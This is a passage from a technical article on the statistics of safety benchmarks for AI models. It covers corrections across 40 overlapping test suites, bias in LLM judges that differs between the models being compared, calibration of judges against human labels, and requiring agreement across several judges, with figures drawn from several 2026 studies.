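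Generating new answers for every suite would also make the 40 suites' errors independent, even if the suites share prompts. A sign test over suites would then be valid for the null hypothesis that the models are equally safe on each fixed set of prompts. But we would learn little from rejecting that hypothesis, because if all the suites contain the same 80 prompts and A is slightly safer on those, A may be truly ahead on all 40 suites because of a single advantage.

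### A procedure for 40 overlapping suites

For a report that names the suites on which A is safer, the evaluator can combine these methods in the following order.

1. **Fix the claim.** Before running either model, decide which suites belong to the family, and whether the claim covers a wider population of prompts or only the prompts in hand. The remaining steps assume the wider claim.

2. **Build one pool of items.** Give every distinct item an identifier that is the same in all suites. Group near-copies by what they ask for as well as by wording, and put doubtful cases together. Fix the groups before seeing any scores.

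3. **Check that the suites are large enough.** In the running example, a threshold of 6.8 points takes 200 unrelated items or about 170 groups of five near-copies. Adding new kinds of request is far cheaper than adding rewordings.

4. **Collect the answers.** Run both models on each distinct item, several times if possible, and average each model's scores on the item. The same answers can serve every suite that contains the item, because Holm's procedure allows for the resulting dependence.

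5. **Calculate a p-value for each suite.** Apply Miller's clustered formula to the paired differences, with a t-distribution. If the models differ in only a few groups, use the sign test over groups instead, and set the cut-off for switching in advance. With fewer than 11 such groups, the sign test cannot reach Holm's first threshold, and the report should describe the suite as too small to decide. The *evalci* library is designed for paired and clustered data of this kind.

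6. **Correct over all 40 suites with Holm's procedure.** Romano–Wolf resampling is a reasonable alternative if most items appear in most suites and the models differ in many groups. The evaluator has to choose between the two before seeing which one yields more findings.

7. **Report the groups as well as the items.** For each suite, give the gap, its clustered confidence interval, the number of items, the number of groups and the corrected p-value. Results that hold only for the fixed prompts belong in a separate table, labeled as such.

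## What does error control leave out when a judge scores safety?

The Bonferroni correction and concentration bounds limit only sampling error and treat the safety scores as correct. For open-ended responses, those scores usually come from a judge, a language model with a rubric and a cut-off for calling a response unsafe. If the judge is wrong more often about one model than about the other, it shifts the measured gap between them in every suite it scores, and adding items does not remove the shift.

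### Judge errors that differ by model

Let θ be the share of a model's responses that are truly safe, q₁ the probability that the judge labels a safe response safe, and q₀ the probability that it labels an unsafe response unsafe. The share that the judge labels safe is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Suppose A and B both respond safely to 90% of items, and the judge correctly labels 90% of the unsafe responses from each. It wrongly labels 2% of A's safe responses unsafe but 7% of B's, perhaps because B explains its refusals at length. The judged safety rates are then 89.2% for A and 84.7% for B, so A appears 4.5 points safer on every suite.

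With 200 items per suite and a Bonferroni threshold of 6.8 points, A would test as significantly safer on about five of the 40 suites. With 2,000 items, the threshold falls to 2.2 points, and A would test as significantly safer on practically all 40. A test based on Hoeffding's inequality needs more items to detect the shift, but with more than about 7,300 per suite, it would usually find A safer too. The p-values are valid, but only for testing the hypothesis that the two models have the same judged rate.

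A shift of this size is realistic. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on mathematics questions with known answers. Their true accuracies differed by 0.3 points, but their raw scores from one judge differed by 4.6 points in the opposite direction.

### Five prompt sets and five judges

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured how much safety scores depend on the choice of judge. They collected one response from each of 13 open models to every prompt in five benchmarks (HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions). Each benchmark's judge then scored every response, giving 25 combinations of prompt set and judge. Four of the models were standard versions, three were "abliterated" (altered to remove refusals), and six were fine-tuned, some for finance or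 medicine.

All five benchmarks take their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI providers, but their judges apply very different standards. The ForbiddenQuestions judge labeled about 97% of responses to that benchmark's prompts unsafe. For the same responses, the figure was about 45% with StrongREJECT's judge, 35% with HarmEval's, 29% with HEx-PHI's and 12% with JailbreakBench's. The ForbiddenQuestions judge labels almost any answer unsafe, whereas JailbreakBench's checks for specific harmful detail.

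Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that a model's unsafe rate varied more when they swapped judges and kept the prompts fixed (median standard deviation 0.155) than when they swapped prompts and kept the judge fixed (0.099). This is weak evidence that judges matter more than prompts. Swapping judges had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and a one-sided test gave p = 0.05, which would be about 0.10 for a two-sided test. Some of the models are also altered versions of others, so the 13 are not independent. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result "suggestive rather than conclusive".

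The 0.155 figure is large compared with sampling error, whether or not it exceeds the effect of prompts. For a model with a 20% unsafe rate on 200 independent items, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/200), or about 0.03. A confidence interval that covers only sampling error therefore omits a source of variation about five times as large.

### Errors that cancel in a paired difference

Much of that variation may not affect a comparison between two models, because a harsh judge lowers both scores. If q₁ and q₀ are the same for both models, the earlier formula gives

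p_A − p_B = J × (θ_A − θ_B), where J = q₁ + q₀ − 1

J, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. A judge with the same error rates for both models cannot create a gap between equally safe models, but it shrinks real gaps. With J = 0.7, a true difference of 10 points becomes 7, barely above the Bonferroni threshold.

Only the part of the judge's error that differs by model can make A look safer when it is not. If both models respond safely to 90% of items, a one-point difference between them in q₁ (safe responses) shifts the measured gap by 0.9 points, while the same difference in q₀ (unsafe responses) shifts it by only 0.1.

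The 0.155 figure combines the common part with the part that differs by model, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell do not separate them. Their rankings of the models are more informative, because a judge's overall harshness does not change the order. They ranked the models from 1 (least safe) to 13 (safest) under every combination except those with the ForbiddenQuestions judge, which barely distinguishes between models. Models at the extremes hardly moved, with Gemma 2 staying between ranks 11 and 13 and two of the abliterated models between 1 and 4.

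The seven models with average ranks between 5.9 and 10.5 changed rank more, with standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.6 places. One finance model's ranks spanned nine places across the combinations, and those of another finance model and a medical model spanned six each. The judges may not explain all of this movement, because the prompts changed too and models with similar unsafe rates can swap places by chance. But comparisons between similar models, such as a new version and its predecessor, are the most vulnerable to such changes in rank.

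Agreement also depended on the type of harm. For each of ten harm categories, Khan and Hadfield-Menell calculated how strongly model rankings correlated between benchmarks for that harm, and between that harm and others within one benchmark. If the benchmarks measure the harms they are meant to measure, the first correlation should be higher.

| Harm category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
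|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

The first correlation was higher in four of the ten categories, by 0.03 at most. With only 13 models, differences this small mean little, including those in the three categories that narrowly failed. The other three failed by a wide margin. A finding that A is safer on one privacy suite may therefore not hold on another.

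Khan and Hadfield-Menell also read the prompts on which the judges disagreed most. Many were about sensitive topics on which models refuse but still provide some explanation. Some judges label these responses unsafe and others accept them. If A tends to refuse briefly and B tends to refuse and then explain, the choice of judge affects B's score more than A's, so the effect does not cancel when the two are compared.

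A shared judge can also make different suites agree. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that using a language model as judge in both benchmarks predicted similar model rankings better than measuring the same concept did. Wins on ten suites with the same judge may therefore reflect one judge error repeated ten times, and the Bonferroni correction does not remove that error.

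### Carrying results from one benchmark to another

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) examined how much safety results depend on test conditions. The study tested six models on four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that let a model use tools, have it criticize its own draft, or split a task into parts. Gringras pre-registered the main hypotheses and analyzed 60,112 responses.

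To estimate whether the models' relative safety would carry over to other benchmarks and scaffolds, Gringras used generalizability theory. It produces a coefficient between 0 and 1:

G = variance of true model differences / (variance of true model differences + error variance)

The error variance comes from advantages that a model has only on particular benchmarks or scaffolds. A benchmark that is equally hard for every model adds nothing to it, just as a judge that is equally harsh to both models creates no gap between their scores. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) explains that what counts as error depends on the purpose. How well a model fits a scaffold is useful to someone choosing a complete system, but it is error for someone ranking the models themselves.

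Gringras estimated G at 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. If that estimate is right, only a quarter of the variance in the models' average scores would carry over to similar benchmarks and scaffolds, and the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds typically moves the gap between two models by about 6 points. The sampling of items moves it by roughly one point, so adding items to the same four benchmarks would barely help. Gringras projects that G would rise to 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds.

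The interval is so wide that it rules out very little. The analysis used only five of the six models, because one had no valid sycophancy results. It also did not test any of the four pre-registered hypotheses. Dropping the sycophancy benchmark raises G to 0.58. In an earlier post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras reported a G of 0.000 and wrote that safety rankings "reverse completely" between benchmarks. The October 2026 version of the paper no longer supports so strong a claim, because its data cannot establish whether an overall safety score is reliable.

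The study also shows how much the scoring method can matter. On 70 multiple-choice sycophancy items, GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 15 points. When the models answered the same items in their own words and a judge scored the answers, Opus led by 15 points. The format and the scoring method changed together, so the judge may not be the cause. The choice of items may also have contributed, since Opus led by 6.5 points on the full set of 500 multiple-choice items.

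On the refusal benchmark, Gringras compared labels from two judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, which agreed on 94.7% of 3,451 records. The published counts imply 95.4% agreement on other models' responses and 91.6% on Opus's own. The rate of disagreement therefore varied with the model being judged, though the counts don't show which judge was right.

### Calibration against human labels

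One remedy is to have people label some of the responses and use their labels to correct the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates q₁ and q₀ from responses labeled by both people and the judge. Solving the first formula for θ then gives a corrected safe rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The evaluator needs labels for both models. In the example with the 4.5-point shift, applying the judge's error rates on B's responses to both models would increase the false gap to 5.4 points, because the correction divides by J. In Fiedler's simulations, a shared correction was worse than no correction when J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other. With real biology questions, one judge had a J of about 0.18 for one model and 0.53 for the other. Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and reporting the difference before relying on a shared correction.

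The corrected rate is uncertain because it depends on a limited number of labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends prediction-powered inference, which estimates the judge's average error from a random sample of human-labeled items, subtracts it from the judge's average over all items, and widens the confidence interval to account for the uncertainty in that estimate. This step is needed even when the judge agrees closely with people. In one simulation with two-way labels such as safe and unsafe, a judge's agreement with people was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, but tests on its raw scores still gave false positives about 37% of the time.

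The number of labels limits the precision. If people label n_h of a suite's n items, and ρ² is the squared correlation between human and judge scores, the effective number of human-labeled items is

n_h / (1 − ρ²(1 − n_h/n))

With 30 labeled items out of 200 and ρ² = 0.4, the lowest value the paper recommends aiming for, this comes to about 45 items. If ρ² is also 0.4 for the paired differences, the Bonferroni threshold in the running example rises from 6.8 to 14.4 points. Extending the suite to 2,000 items without adding labels lowers the threshold only to 13.8 points. Labeling 30 items for both models in each of 40 suites would take 2,400 labels.

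Correcting a judge's scores with human labels only moves them towards the labelers' view of what counts as unsafe. Other people may disagree with that view, for example about whether a refusal followed by an explanation violates someone's privacy. A later model with a different style would also need new labels.

### Agreement across several judges

An evaluator can also require that a difference hold under several judges. Because it must hold under every judge, the intersection-union argument applies, and the evaluator doesn't need to correct for the number of judges. The evaluator takes the largest of the judges' p-values for each suite, then applies Holm's procedure across the 40 suites. In the example with the 4.5-point shift, a second judge that treated both models alike would block nearly all of the false findings.

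Accepting a difference that appears under any one judge has the opposite effect. With four judges and 40 suites, the evaluator makes 160 comparisons, and the Bonferroni threshold rises from 6.8 to 7.6 points. The higher threshold accounts for the additional sampling error, but the evaluator can still pick the judge whose errors favor A.

Requiring all judges to agree reduces power, because the least accurate judge can block a real finding. For a judge with J = 0.5, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 5, which is below the threshold. A judge that labels 97% of responses unsafe would block almost every claim. The evaluator therefore has to use human labels to identify and exclude uninformative judges before comparing the models.

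The rule also fails if the judges share an error. Three of the five judges in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study use the same model, GPT-4o-mini, with different rubrics. Judges from different developers may share errors too. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* describes a panel of six judges from six providers that scored 860 student essays on four topics. The panel's average scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the scores from trained human raters did not (p = 0.47). With 30 human labels per topic, prediction-powered inference removed the false finding (p = 0.31). The panel averaged the judges' scores instead of requiring every judge to agree, so this does not test the rule directly, but it shows that errors can survive averaging across six models.
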